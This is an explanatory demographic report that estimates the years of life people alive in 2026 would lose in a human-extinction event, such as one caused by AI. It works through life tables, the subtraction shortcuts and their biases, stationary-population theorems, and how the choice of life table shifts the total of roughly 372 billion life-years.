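# How many years of life would be lost if an AI catastrophe killed everyone alive

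## Why count years as well as deaths

Years of life lost is a measure of early death. It adds up the further years that each person killed by a disease, a war or an accident could have expected to live. Health agencies calculate it for malaria, heart disease and road crashes. It can also be calculated for an event that kills everyone, such as a catastrophe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. The death toll would then equal the world's population, about 8.3 billion according to INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations figures from the French institute for demographic research.

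Those 8.3 billion people include newborns and people aged 100, who would lose very different amounts of life. If everyone alive died at once, how many years would they lose in total, not counting the lives of people who would otherwise have been born later?

### Why anyone asks

Charities and health agencies have to choose between problems that harm people in different ways and at different ages, so they often compare them in years of life. According to the World Health Organization (WHO), ischaemic heart disease, the leading cause of death, killed about 9.5 million people in 2023 and caused the loss of 210 million years of healthy life (Global Issues, *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says*, 2026). An extinction toll given only in deaths can't be compared with the second figure.

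Counting years instead of deaths changes each age group's share of the loss. In the COVID-19 pandemic, people over 65 accounted for 64 per cent of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) but 43 per cent of the years of life lost, according to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2023*. People under 45 accounted for 5 per cent of the deaths and 10 per cent of the years.

Counting years instead of deaths makes the toll of extinction look larger relative to ordinary mortality. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that about 61 million people died in 2023, so 8.3 billion deaths would equal about 136 years of deaths at that rate. But most people who die in an ordinary year are old. In *Demographic perspectives on the mortality of COVID-19 and other epidemics*, Goldstein and Lee (2020) estimate that an American at the average age of death in 2017 had about ten years left, while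 the average living American in 2020 had 45.8. The two figures come from different kinds of life table, so their ratio is rough, and it would be smaller in countries where more people die young. Still, the average person killed in an extinction would lose several times as many years as the average American who dies in an ordinary year.

There is also a philosophical reason to count years. The standard argument for preventing extinction appeals to the vast number of people who could live in the future. It depends on what Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calls the total view, on which creating a person who will have fifty happy years is as good as adding fifty happy years to the life of someone who already exists. Many people reject this. On a person-affecting view, in the sense used here, only what happens to people who already exist counts. Lewis wanted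 to know how strong the case for reducing extinction risk would be on that view. He estimated a cost of roughly $9,200 per year of life saved, which is worse value than the best global health programmes but better value than extra health spending in rich countries. His inputs are open to dispute, but he could not have made this comparison without converting deaths into years of life.

This estimate takes a narrow person-affecting view and counts only people alive now. Some wider person-affecting views count everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes, so a bomb set to go off in a thousand years would still harm its victims. A near-termist estimate leaves out benefits to distant future generations but can still include children born in the next few decades.

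### Life expectancy and the life table

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which newborns would die under a given set of death rates. The world figure for 2026 is 73.8 years, according to United Nations data republished by the statistics website GeoRank.

Remaining life expectancy, written e(x), is the average number of further years lived by people who have reached age x. A 30-year-old in 2026 has 48.0 years left on average and can expect to die at about 78. Subtracting 30 from life expectancy at birth, which is 73.8, gives only 43.8 years, because the figure at birth includes people who die before 30. For an 80-year-old, the same subtraction gives a negative number, whereas the table gives 8.5 years. A one-year-old has 74.7 years left, more than a newborn, because the first year is unusually dangerous.

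All these figures come out of a life table, which turns death rates at each age into survival chances and remaining life expectancy. Our World in Data, in *Life expectancy* (2017), describes how statisticians build one. They start with the death rate m in an age band n years wide, and convert it into a probability of dying within the band, often with the formula

q = 1 − exp(−n × m).

A death rate of 1 per cent a year over five years gives a probability of 4.9 per cent. (It falls slightly short of 5 per cent because the number of people still at risk shrinks as some of them die.) Applying these probabilities one after another to an imaginary 100,000 newborns gives the number still alive at each later age. On the 2026 world table about 97,400 reach their first birthday, 83,100 reach 60 and 49,000 reach 80. To find e(x), the statistician adds up all the years that the survivors to age x go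 on to live and divides by the number of those survivors. With l(x) for the number alive at age x, this is

e(x) = (1 / l(x)) × ∫ l(a) da, taken from age x to the end of the table.

The 2026 figures come from a period life table, which applies one year's death rates to a whole life and ignores later changes in mortality. A cohort life table uses the death rates that people born in one year have faced or are projected to face as they age. In Japan, for example, period life expectancy at birth rose from 82.3 years in 2005 to 84.6 in 2019, so people born there in 2005 are already facing lower death rates than those used to calculate the 2005 figure.

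### From one person to a population

A life table shows how many more years people of a given age can expect to live, on average. Calculating the years a whole population would lose also requires its age structure, the number of people at each age. According to INED, 21.4 per cent of people in Europe are 65 or over, compared with 3.8 per cent in Africa and 10.6 per cent worldwide.

Average years left is remaining life expectancy averaged over everyone alive. Demographers call it population average remaining years of life, or PARYL. Take a household of three people aged 10, 30 and 80. On the 2026 world table they have 66.8, 48.0 and 8.5 years left, which makes 123.3 in total and 41.1 each. For a country the procedure is the same with more people in it. If N(x) is the number of people aged x,

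average years left = Σ N(x) e(x) / Σ N(x).

Rousson and Locatelli (2022), in *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality*, calculated the average years of life remaining for men and women in twelve European countries. The averages range from 35.7 years for Lithuanian men to 45.8 for women in Luxembourg. A long life expectancy does not guarantee a high average. In 2019, life expectancy at birth was 86.2 years for Spanish women and 84.7 for Norwegian women. Yet the Spanish women alive in 2020 had 43.4 years left on average, compared with 45.3 for the Norwegian women, because a larger share of the Spanish women were already old.

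### Years of life lost and DALYs

Years of life lost (YLL) are the years between a person's death and the age they would have reached according to a chosen life table. On the 2026 world table, a death at 30 counts as 48.0 YLL. WHO applies a single reference table to everyone, with very low death rates and a life expectancy at birth of 92 years, as Our World in Data's *Burden of disease* (2024) explains. A newborn's death therefore counts as 92 YLL in WHO's statistics and 73.8 on the world table.

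The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, brings in illness as well. One DALY is the loss of one year of full health. WHO, in *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024), obtains the DALYs for a disease by adding its YLL to the years of healthy life that people lose while living with it. For that second part, statisticians multiply the number of people who have a condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If ten people live for a year with a condition whose weight is 0.2, they lose two DALYs between them. This allows an agency to compare measles, which kills, with cataracts, which blind. The DALY was an early innovation of the Global Burden of Disease project, as its researchers recall in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, and WHO later adopted it. (Early versions also gave more weight to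 years lived at some ages than at others.)

If everyone dies, nobody is left to live with a disability, so the DALYs equal the YLL. YLL makes no deduction for the lost years that victims would have spent in poor health. Worldwide healthy life expectancy was 62.8 years in 2023, against a total of 73.3, according to WHO estimates reported by Global Issues. Lewis thought the deduction would be fairly small, since it would halve the total only if everyone would otherwise have lived on with a disability weight of 0.5, roughly that of major depression or blindness.

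### The basic identity

With these terms in place, the harm that a possible catastrophe does to people now alive comes down to one multiplication:

expected life-years lost = probability of the catastrophe × number of people killed × average years left.

"Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose 1,000 people live on an island, they have an average of 40 years left to live, and a volcano has a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × 40, or 400 life-years. A project that cut the chance to 0.9 per cent would reduce the expected loss by 40 life-years.

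The rest of this report is about the third term, the average years people have left. The first term, the risk of extinction, is far less certain, and published estimates of it differ enormously. The second is the world population. Multiplying the population by the average years left gives the loss if the catastrophe happens, which for 2026 is well over 300 billion life-years.

Lewis estimated that 247 billion years of life would be lost in a population of 7.6 billion. He subtracted a mean age of 38 from a worldwide life expectancy of 70.5, which left 32.5 years per person. The same subtraction fails for the 30-year-old, and Lewis himself called it naive.

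### No selection when everyone dies

In most disasters, the years lost per death depend on who dies. If D(x) is the number of deaths at age x, the average loss is

Σ D(x) e(x) / Σ D(x),

and two epidemics with equal death tolls can give very different answers. Goldstein and Lee calculated that Americans who died of COVID-19 had 11.7 years left on average, about a quarter of the 45.8 years left to the population as a whole. The disease killed mostly old people. Selection can also favour the old: the Americans who died in the influenza epidemic of 1918 were about 30 on average, and had some 38.8 years left.

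When everyone dies, D(x) equals N(x) at every age, so the formula becomes the one for average years left, and there is no need to estimate how deaths are distributed by age. The 330 million Americans alive in 2020 had about 15 billion years left between them, all of which would have been lost if everyone had died. Applying the COVID-19 average of 11.7 years per death would have put the loss at 3.9 billion years.

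Other studies of the pandemic give different averages, all low by comparison. Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and colleagues (2021), in *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries*, found an average of 16 years lost per death. The people who died were 72.9 years old on average, in countries where life expectancy at birth averaged 74.85, so subtraction would have suggested a loss of about two years. *Premature mortality attributable to COVID-19* covers 17 countries and reports an average of 8.7 years, ranging from 2.7 in Australia to 19.3 in Ukraine, but it counts years only up to age 80, so a death at 85 adds nothing to the total. WHO's totals for 2020 and 2021, 336.8 million life-years lost and 14.9 million excess deaths, work out to 22.6 years per death. These studies differ in the countries they cover, the deaths they include and the length of life they count as full, so none of their averages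 should be used as a general rate for converting deaths into years.

People who die of an infection in a pandemic are often sicker than others of their age, so a life table based only on age overestimates the years they lose. Goldstein and Lee cite an estimate that COVID-19 victims had about one year less of remaining life expectancy than their contemporaries, which would make the 11.7 too high by around 8 per cent. Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues give the same warning about their own total. An estimate for extinction needs no such correction, because the healthy and the sick would all die, and the death rates in a life table already average over both at each age.

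### What the sum assumes

The calculation assumes that everyone dies at about the same time. If a catastrophe took thirty years to unfold, many people now alive would die of something else first, and many of its victims would be people who have not been born yet. Lewis similarly argues that, on the narrow person-affecting view, averting an extinction ten years from now is worth less than averting one today, because some of today's people will have died by then and their replacements do not count.

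This report assumes ordinary lifespans, of the kind that life tables record or project. If some people now alive would otherwise have lived for centuries, which Lewis allows is possible, the loss would be larger, but we can't calculate it from any existing life table.

Counting years also assumes that death is bad for people because it deprives them of further life. A philosopher who rejects that view could accept every figure in the calculation and still deny that the total measures a harm.

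## Adding up the years left to everyone alive

With N(x) people at each age x, the total loss L is the numerator in the formula for average years left:

L = Σ N(x) × e(x).

On United Nations figures for 1 July 2026, L is about 372 billion life-years. Divided among 8.3 billion people, that is 44.8 years each.

### Two columns of figures

The sum needs N(x) and e(x), and both come from the Population Division of the United Nations (UN). Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the UN's projected number of people in each five-year age group, from 642 million children under five to 672,000 people aged 100 or more. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives estimates up to the start of 2024 and projections after that. For each of 237 countries or areas, UN demographers start with the 1950 population by age and sex and move it forward one year at a time,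 making survivors a year older, adding births, and adding or subtracting migrants.

The years left come from the UN's life table for 2026, which GeoRank reproduces for single ages. GeoRank gives each figure as an expected age at death, so subtracting the current age gives e(x). The UN publishes years left, and Our World in Data's *Life expectancy at birth* (2024) explains that its chart adds the current age, so a 65-year-old with 17 years left appears as 82. Multiplying N(x) by the expected age at death would count the years people have already lived and greatly inflate the total, to 657 billion years.

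The population figures are in five-year groups, so each group needs a single value of e(x), and the value at the middle of the group is a good choice. The 30–34 group includes everyone from their 30th birthday up to their 35th, so its members are about 32.5 years old on average. GeoRank has an expected age at death of 78.2 for people aged 32 and 78.3 for people aged 33, and the midpoint is 78.25. Subtracting 32.5 leaves 45.75 years each. The group's 595.5 million people would therefore lose 27.2 billion years in total.

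### The 2026 total

The same steps for every age group give the following table.

| Age | People (millions) | Share of people | Years left at mid-group | Life-years lost (billions) | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 642.4 | 7.7% | 73.60 | 47.3 | 12.7% |
| 5–9 | 667.6 | 8.0% | 69.15 | 46.2 | 12.4% |
| 10–14 | 689.3 | 8.3% | 64.35 | 44.4 | 11.9% |
| 15–19 | 666.3 | 8.0% | 59.60 | 39.7 | 10.7% |
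| 20–24 | 629.0 | 7.6% | 54.95 | 34.6 | 9.3% |
| 25–29 | 605.4 | 7.3% | 50.35 | 30.5 | 8.2% |
| 30–34 | 595.5 | 7.2% | 45.75 | 27.2 | 7.3% |
| 35–39 | 604.7 | 7.3% | 41.15 | 24.9 | 6.7% |
| 40–44 | 553.9 | 6.7% | 36.55 | 20.2 | 5.4% |
| 45–49 | 491.3 | 5.9% | 32.15 | 15.8 | 4.2% |
| 50–54 | 462.7 | 5.6% | 27.85 | 12.9 | 3.5% |
| 55–59 | 432.7 | 5.2% | 23.70 | 10.3 | 2.8% |
| 60–64 | 379.6 | 4.6% | 19.80 | 7.5 | 2.0% |
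| 65–69 | 295.8 | 3.6% | 16.15 | 4.8 | 1.3% |
| 70–74 | 243.5 | 2.9% | 12.90 | 3.1 | 0.8% |
| 75–79 | 167.0 | 2.0% | 9.90 | 1.7 | 0.4% |
| 80–84 | 94.8 | 1.1% | 7.35 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| 85–89 | 52.6 | 0.6% | 5.30 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 90 and over | 26.4 | 0.3% | 3.5 | 0.1 | under 0.1% |
| Everyone | 8,300.7 | 100% | 44.8 | 372.0 | 100% |

(Rounding explains why some columns do not add up exactly.)

People under 20 make up 32 per cent of the population but would lose 48 per cent of the years. People aged 65 and over make up 11 per cent and would lose 3 per cent. Half of those killed would be younger than the median age of 31.1, but people under about 21 would account for half of the lost years. The 642 million children under five would lose more than four times as many years in total as the 880 million people aged 65 and over.

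Errors in death rates at very old ages make little difference to the total, because leaving out everyone over 80 would lower it by only 0.3 per cent. Errors in the count of small children matter more. Censuses often miss small children, and the UN's demographers have to adjust for that. If the adjusted figure for under-fives were still 5 per cent too low, the true total would be 2.4 billion years (0.6 per cent) higher.

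The table above uses an average of male and female death rates. Calculating the years separately for each sex gives 180.7 billion for 4.17 billion males (43.3 years each) and 191.0 billion for 4.13 billion females (46.2 years each). The total is 371.7 billion years, within 0.1% of the first answer.

The choice of age within each group matters more. Using e(x) at the youngest age in each group, such as 30 for people aged 30 to 34, would overstate the total by about 17 billion years. The total also depends on the life table, since other tables give different values of e(x).

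### Subtracting age from life expectancy

A quicker method, used by Lewis and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to subtract the mean age from life expectancy at birth. The mean age in the table above is 34.3, so for 2026 this gives 73.8 − 34.3 = 39.5 years per person. The total is then 328 billion years, which is 44 billion, or 12 per cent, too low.

There is nothing wrong with subtraction as such. Each person's years left equal the age at which they can expect to die minus their present age, and the same is true of the averages:

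average years left = average expected age at death − average age.

The figure of 73.8 is too low here because it is the expected age at death of a newborn. Everyone older has already survived some of the risks built into that figure, so their expected age at death is higher. For a 65-year-old, it is 82.9. The average over everyone alive is 79.1, and 79.1 − 34.3 gives the correct 44.8.

A good part of the gap opens in the first year of life, when the expected age at death rises from 73.8 to 75.7. The shortcut is therefore least accurate in countries where many children die. In the country at the bottom of GeoRank's list, life expectancy at birth is 55.0 years, but a 30-year-old can expect to die at 67.2, so subtraction underestimates that person's remaining years by about 12. In Monaco, at the top of the ranking in *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026*, the two figures are 86.7 and 87.3, so the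 error is only 0.6 years.

It also goes badly wrong for old people. Across the 341 million people aged 75 and over, it produces a total of minus 2.7 billion years, when the life table gives them plus 2.7 billion. People aged 65 and over have only 3 per cent of the years at stake, but they account for about a quarter of the 44 billion missing years. (Anyone who applied the shortcut person by person would notice the negative numbers at once. Applied to an average, it hides them.)

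Using the median age instead of the mean gives 73.8 − 31.1 = 42.7 years each, or 354 billion in total. This is closer to the right answer, but only because two errors partly cancel. The starting figure of 73.8 is still 5.3 years too low. The method also subtracts 3.2 years too little, because the median age is below the mean, which is pulled up by old people spread over a long range of ages. In a population with a different age structure, the two errors could have quite different sizes and might not offset each other.

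### Looking up a single age

A better shortcut is to use the life table only once, at the mean age. On the 2026 table, a person of the mean age, 34.3, has 44.0 years left. Multiplying this by the world population gives 365 billion years, which is 2 per cent too low.

The remaining gap comes from the shape of e(x). Getting a year older uses up a year of life, but it also means that one has escaped the risk of dying in that year, which pushes the expected age at death later. Written as a rate, with m(x) for the death rate at age x,

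change in e(x) per year of age = m(x) × e(x) − 1.

For people in their twenties, m(x) is close to zero, and years left fall by 0.93 for each extra year of age. Years left fall by 0.83 for people in their fifties and by only 0.40 for people in their eighties. A graph of e(x) therefore slopes down steeply at first and then flattens.

On a curve of that shape, the average of two points lies above the curve at the age halfway between them. For example, two people aged 10 and 80 have 66.8 and 8.5 years left, an average of 37.7. Their mean age is 45, but a 45-year-old has only 34.3 years left. For the world as a whole, the difference is only 0.8 years, because most people are at ages where the graph is almost straight.

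Reading the table at the median age gives the population's median remaining life expectancy. Sanderson and Scherbov (2005) point this out in *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age*. Half of the people are at ages with more years left, and half are at ages with fewer. For the world in 2026, the median is 47.0 years. That correctly describes the person in the middle, but calculating a total requires the mean. Multiplying the median by the population gives 390 billion life-years, which is too many.

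| Method | Years each | Total (billions) | Error (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum over all ages | 44.8 | 372 | – |
| Life expectancy at birth minus mean age | 39.5 | 328 | −44 |
| Life expectancy at birth minus median age | 42.7 | 354 | −18 |
| Remaining life expectancy at the mean age | 44.0 | 365 | −7 |
| Remaining life expectancy at the median age | 47.0 | 390 | +18 |

If only a mean age and a life table are available, using the remaining life expectancy, e(x), at the mean age is good enough for most purposes. A full age structure makes this and other shortcuts unnecessary.

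### Life lived equals life left

In a stationary population, an idealised one where births equal deaths and the number of people at each age stays constant, the mean age equals the average years left. This theorem offers a way to check the arithmetic. *Life lived equals life left in stationary populations* (Goldstein, 2009) gives a short proof.

A small example makes the result less surprising. Imagine a village with two births every year. One of the two children will live to exactly 60 and the other to exactly 90, so life expectancy at birth is 75. After the village has gone on like this for a century, it contains 60 people of the shorter-lived kind, one at each year of age, and 90 of the longer-lived kind. The first group has lived 30 years on average and has 30 left. The second has lived 45 and has 45 left. Over all 150 villagers, both averages come to

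(60 × 30 + 90 × 45) / 150 = 39 years.

The general proof does the same thing for a population with any pattern of survival. Let l(a) be the proportion of newborns who reach age a, and let ω be the highest age anyone reaches.

1. With the same number of births every year, the number of people aged a is proportional to l(a). Adding l(a) over all ages gives life expectancy at birth, e(0), so the share of the population at age a is l(a) / e(0).

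2. The mean age is therefore

   ā = (1 / e(0)) × ∫ a l(a) da, taken from 0 to ω.

3. By the same weighting, average years left are

   ē = (1 / e(0)) × ∫ e(a) l(a) da, taken from 0 to ω.

4. Remaining life expectancy e(a) is the sum of l(x) over all ages x above a, divided by l(a). Multiplying by l(a) cancels the division, which leaves

   ē = (1 / e(0)) × ∫ [ ∫ l(x) dx, taken from a to ω ] da, taken from 0 to ω.

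5. The double integral adds up l(x) for every pair of ages in which a is below x. Now take the pairs in the other order, fixing x first. The ages a below x span exactly x years, so l(x) goes into the sum x times over, and

   ē = (1 / e(0)) × ∫ x l(x) dx, taken from 0 to ω.

6. This is the formula for ā in step 2, with the letter x in place of a. So ē = ā.

Goldstein notes that Kim and Aron had derived the same result in a different way in 1989, and that a more general form was already known in renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with things that wear out and are replaced.

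The equality holds for more than the averages. Vaupel writes in *Life lived and left* that age composition and the distribution of remaining lifespans are identical in a stationary population. *On the Three Properties of Stationary Populations and knotting with Non-Stationary Populations* (2018) illustrates this with a life table for women in 2006. In the stationary population based on this table, 14.8 per cent of women are aged 70 to 90, and the same share have 70 to 90 years left.

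Biologists can use this equality to estimate the ages of wild fruit flies, which are hard to tell directly. They catch the flies, keep them in cages and record when each one dies. If the wild population is roughly stationary, the distribution of times from capture to death roughly matches the distribution of ages at capture. *Generalization of Carey's Equality and a Theorem on Stationary Population* (2015) gives an example using Mediterranean fruit flies. The equality is named after the entomologist James Carey, although according to Carey and Rao (2025), in *Stationary Population Dynamics Reveal a Structural Typology of Global Aging*, Nicolas Brouard discovered it independently.

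One might expect both averages to be half of life expectancy at birth, since a person picked at random should be about halfway through life. In the village, half of life expectancy would be 37.5, but the true figure is 39. Goldstein gives the exact relation:

ā = ē = (e(0) / 2) × (1 + CV²),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of age at death divided by e(0). The village has a standard deviation of 15 years, so CV is 0.2 and the formula gives 37.5 × 1.04 = 39. Only if everyone died at the same age would CV be zero and the answer be exactly half.

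The extra term is needed because people with long lives are around for longer. People who will live to 90 make up half of the village's newborns but 60 per cent of everyone alive at any moment, so the average lifespan is 78 years for the living and 75 for newborns. Subtracting the mean age from life expectancy at birth gives 75 − 39 = 36 years left, three fewer than the correct 39. This error appears whenever lifespans vary, even if the population is not growing and, as in the village, nobody dies young.

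### Why the world has more life left than lived

The world's population is not stationary. People have lived 34.3 years on average and have 44.8 left. Goldstein notes that average years left exceed the mean age in a population growing at a steady rate and fall below it in a shrinking one.

People who will die at exactly 80 illustrate why. If the number of births never changed, their ages would be spread evenly from 0 to 80, and on average they would have lived 40 years and have 40 left. If births had been rising by 1 per cent a year, more of them would have been born recently, so their mean age would be 34.7 and they would have an average of 45.3 years left. The same argument works for people who will die at any other age, so it works for the population as a whole.

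World births are no longer rising in this steady way, and there are now fewer children under five than children aged 10 to 14. But the older generations are still much smaller than they would be in a stationary population. If birth numbers had always been constant and everyone had always faced the death rates of 2026, there would be about 91 people aged 50 to 54 for every 100 children under five, but there are 72. There would be nearly 70 people aged 70 to 74, but there are 38. The older generations are smaller because fewer babies were born when they were, and because death rates were higher for much of their lives.

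The theorem allows two checks on the total of 372 billion. The first tests the life table and the use of each age group's midpoint. It replaces the real population with a stationary one, using survival chances from the same table (interpolated where GeoRank gives only some ages). In that population, the mean age and the average years left are both about 40.1 years. A systematic error in the years-left column, or a poor choice of mid-group ages, would have made the two figures differ.

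The second check concerns the size of the total. A stationary population of 8.3 billion people with 2026 death rates would have about 333 billion years left. The real population is younger, with a mean age of 34.3 instead of 40.1, so its total has to be higher. This difference in age structure accounts for the 39 billion years between the two totals.

Neither check tests the UN's population counts. Carey and Rao's calculation for 2020 provides an outside comparison. They find a mean age of 32.7 years and an average of 44.2 years left, compared with 39.0 for both in the matching stationary population. The 2020 figures are close to those for 2026, although death rates were higher in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their figures also confirm the bias in the subtraction shortcut. Life expectancy at birth was 72.0 years in their table, and subtracting the mean age gives 39.3, almost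 five years below the average they calculated directly.

### Ageing and longer lives

When a population ages, more of its people are at ages where e(x) is low, so the average number of years left falls. Falling death rates raise the average by raising e(x) at each age. Whether people have more or fewer years left on average than their predecessors did depends on which effect is larger.

A simple account of one year shows the size of each effect. Suppose death rates stay as they are. During the year the 8.3 billion people alive use up about 8.3 billion of their remaining years. Newborns bring in new ones: with roughly 130 million births and 73.8 years each, about 9.6 billion. In general, with B for births and N for population,

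change in L over a year = B × e(0) − N.

The total therefore grows by about 1.3 billion years, or a third of one per cent. The population grows faster than that. With about 61 million deaths, it gains some 69 million people, or 0.8 per cent. The years left rise more slowly than the number of people who share them, and the average falls by about 0.2 years. (In a stationary population B × e(0) is equal to N, and nothing changes.)

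Falling death rates counteract this. To keep the average steady, remaining life expectancy across people's current ages would have to rise by about 0.2 years each year. According to GeoRank, life expectancy at birth rose by about 0.33 years a year between 2000 and 2019, but some of that rise came from fewer deaths in early childhood, which add nothing to the years a 40-year-old has left. The two effects seem to be about the same size now.

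Over a longer period, falling death rates have slightly more than offset the ageing of the population. Carey and Rao calculate that the mean age of the world's population rose by 6.8 years between 1970 and 2020, but the average person had 1.6 more years left at the end of that period than at the start.

The same thing has happened in some countries. In Germany, according to Sanderson and Scherbov, the median age rose from 34.5 in 1960 to 39.9 in 2000, but remaining life expectancy at the median age rose only slightly, from 38.9 to 39.2 years. Because this measure is a median, its level is not comparable with the averages above, but the same two factors affect it.

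Ageing can also outpace gains in life expectancy for decades, leaving a person of median age with fewer years to live. Sanderson and Scherbov forecast that Japan's median age would rise from 41.3 in 2000 to 55.0 in 2040, and that remaining life expectancy at that age would fall from 41.1 to 35.0 years. After 2040, they expected the median age to rise more slowly and remaining life expectancy to recover. For Germany, they forecast that it would drop to 35.9 years in 2020 and then climb to 43.5 in 2090.

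These forecasts assumed that life expectancy would keep rising by about two years per decade, and their margins of error are wide. The 95 per cent interval for Germany in 2090 runs from 34.4 to 53.5 years, which includes both a fall and a large rise from the 2000 level. Germany has also aged more slowly than forecast. The central forecast put its median age at 47.4 in 2020, but the UN projection that Visic reproduces puts it at 45.7 in 2026.

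People alive today have more years left in total than they have lived, but Carey and Rao's projections suggest that this surplus will shrink. They divide the years left by the years lived, which gave a ratio of 1.35 for the world in 2020. On the 2026 figures the ratio is 1.31. It is about 1.9 in the youngest group of countries and about 0.8 in the oldest, where the average person has more years behind than ahead. Carey and Rao expect 35 countries, including Japan, Italy, Germany, South Korea and Spain, to be in the oldest group by 2050, and no country to remain in the youngest group by 2100.

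## How the choice of life table and date changes the total

The figure of 372 billion life-years is based on the UN's world life table for 2026 and a catastrophe in that year. Other life tables give totals between about 300 and 480 billion. Postponing the catastrophe by twenty years cuts the total to 220 billion if only people alive in 2026 count, but leaves it almost unchanged if people born in the meantime count too.

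### One world table or one for each country

On the world table, every 30-year-old has 48.0 years left. GeoRank also lists figures for 197 countries, which give a 30-year-old 37.2 years in Nigeria and 55.6 in Japan, so the world figure is too high for Nigeria and too low for Japan. These errors don't quite cancel in a world total, because children live disproportionately in countries with high death rates and old people in countries with low ones. The world death rate at 80 mostly reflects countries where many people reach 80, so applying it to a Nigerian child assumes that her risk of dying at 80 will be like that of an 80-year-old in East Asia or Europe.

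The world life table overstates the years of life Africans would lose. Africa has 1.58 billion people with a median age of 19.5, according to Visic, and its life expectancy at birth is 64.8 years, 9.0 below the world figure. The gap is smaller for adults. In Nigeria, according to GeoRank, the expected age at death is 18.8 years below the world's at birth, 10.8 below at 30 and 5.7 below at 65. Weighting the African countries by population gives a 30-year-old an expected age at death of about 71.4, against 78.0 on the world table, a gap of 6.6 years. Most Africans are younger than 30, so 7 years is a fair guess for the average gap among Africans.

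Christianity Daily's *Africa could become world's largest hub for young people by 2073* cites Pew figures showing that about 60 per cent of Africans are under 25, which suggests a mean age of about 24. Africans would then have about 54 years left each on the world life table, or 86 billion in total, but about 47 each with local death rates, or 75 billion. The world table overstates Africa's loss by roughly 11 billion years.

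Outside Africa, the world table underestimates remaining life expectancy in some countries and overestimates it in others. For a 30-year-old, its figure is 3.0 years too low in the United States and 7.6 years too low in Japan, but 2.4 years too high in India and 4.6 years too high in Pakistan. Weighted by population, these errors nearly cancel out.

Across all the countries on the list, the average expected age at death for a 30-year-old is 76.8, which is 1.2 years below the figure in the world table. If that difference were the same at every age, using country tables would lower the total by about 10 billion years, to 362 billion. The 10 billion figure is rough because the difference should be larger for children and close to zero for old people, but the correction is probably no more than a few per cent.

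### Death rates that keep falling

A period table applies today's death rates at every age, so a five-year-old is counted as facing the rates of today's 80-year-olds when she reaches 80 in 2101. Such assumptions have been far too pessimistic in the past. World life expectancy at birth was 46.4 years in 1950, but it had risen to 60.5 by 1980, when people born in 1950 were only 30.

Sanderson and Scherbov (2005), in *A New Perspective on Population Aging*, describe the two kinds of table as two extreme ways of forming expectations, neither of which they consider plausible. Someone who relies on a period table expects death rates never to change, while someone who relies on a cohort table is supposed to foresee every change. They find that the choice hardly affects their own measure, prospective age, which is the age at which people in a chosen standard year have the same remaining life expectancy.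 With 1930 as the standard, a 27-year-old Swedish woman in 1830 had a prospective age of 38.1 on period tables and 39.0 on cohort tables. Most of the difference between the tables cancels because the calculation uses the same kind of table twice, once in each direction. A death toll in life-years uses the table only once, so the full difference remains in the total.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that death rates at every age fall by 1 per cent a year. A person now aged x would then face, s years from now, a death rate of

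m(x + s) × 0.99^s

instead of m(x + s). On the 2026 table, a fall of this size raises period life expectancy at birth by about 0.15 years a year. That is less than half the pace of 2000–2019, but UN projections have tended to assume that progress will slow.

Young people gain most because they have the longest time to benefit. A child aged two or three would have about 8 more years than on the period table, a 32-year-old about 4 more, and a 62-year-old just over 1 more. The gain averages 4.3 years across everyone alive, which raises the total by about 36 billion years, to 408 billion.

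If death rates fell by half a per cent a year, the total would rise by about 17 billion years, and a decline of 2 per cent a year would add more than 80 billion. Death rates can also rise. World life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a total based on a period table for 2021 would assume that year's death rates lasted for the rest of everyone's life. The UN guards against this in its forecasts by leaving out the observations for 2020 to 2023 when fitting its model, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy at birth, projections*. The UN's medium scenario is the mean of thousands of simulated paths.

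The corrections for country and for falling mortality are both meant to estimate how many years people would really have lived. With both applied, the total is about 400 billion years.

### The reference table used by health agencies

The reference table that health agencies apply to every death is based on the lowest observed death rates, so it does not forecast how long people would really have lived. The Global Burden of Disease study's *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) multiplies the number of deaths at each age by a standard life expectancy, derived from the lowest death rate that any country has at each age. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table* describes an earlier version, which used the lowest rates found in any year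 the study covered and any location with more than five million people.

A table made this way combines the best of several populations, so its life expectancy can be higher than any real country's. The WHO reference table gives a life expectancy at birth of 92 years, while the highest national figure for 2026 is 86.7.

That starting value is almost enough to calculate the total. Nobody's expected age at death is below a newborn's, which is 92, so a person aged x has at least 92 − x expected years left. Because death rates are so low, few people die before old age, and the true figure is only slightly above 92 − x for anyone under about 60.

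| Age | Years left, world table for 2026 | Years left, WHO reference table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8 | 92 |
| 10 | 66.8 | at least 82 |
| 30 | 48.0 | at least 62 |
| 60 | 21.7 | at least 32 |
| 80 | 8.5 | at least 12 |

The mean age of the world's population is 34.3, so the average person has at least 57.7 years left on the reference table. The total is at least 479 billion years, 107 billion (29 per cent) more than on the world table. Subtracting mean age from life expectancy at birth gives a close estimate here because few people on the reference table die young.

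The argument for using the same life table everywhere is that deaths at the same age should count equally. With local tables, the death of a 30-year-old would count for 37 years in Nigeria and 56 in Japan. An agency that wanted to save as many years as possible would then have a reason to prefer the Japanese patient, because Nigerians are more likely to die of other things. Higher mortality in a country would make each death there count for less, which seems perverse in a measure meant to show where health is worst. Local tables would give less weight to the early deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where the mean age at death in 2023 was 38.0 for women and 35.6 for men, compared with 80.9 and 74.8 in high-income countries, according to the GBD collaborators.

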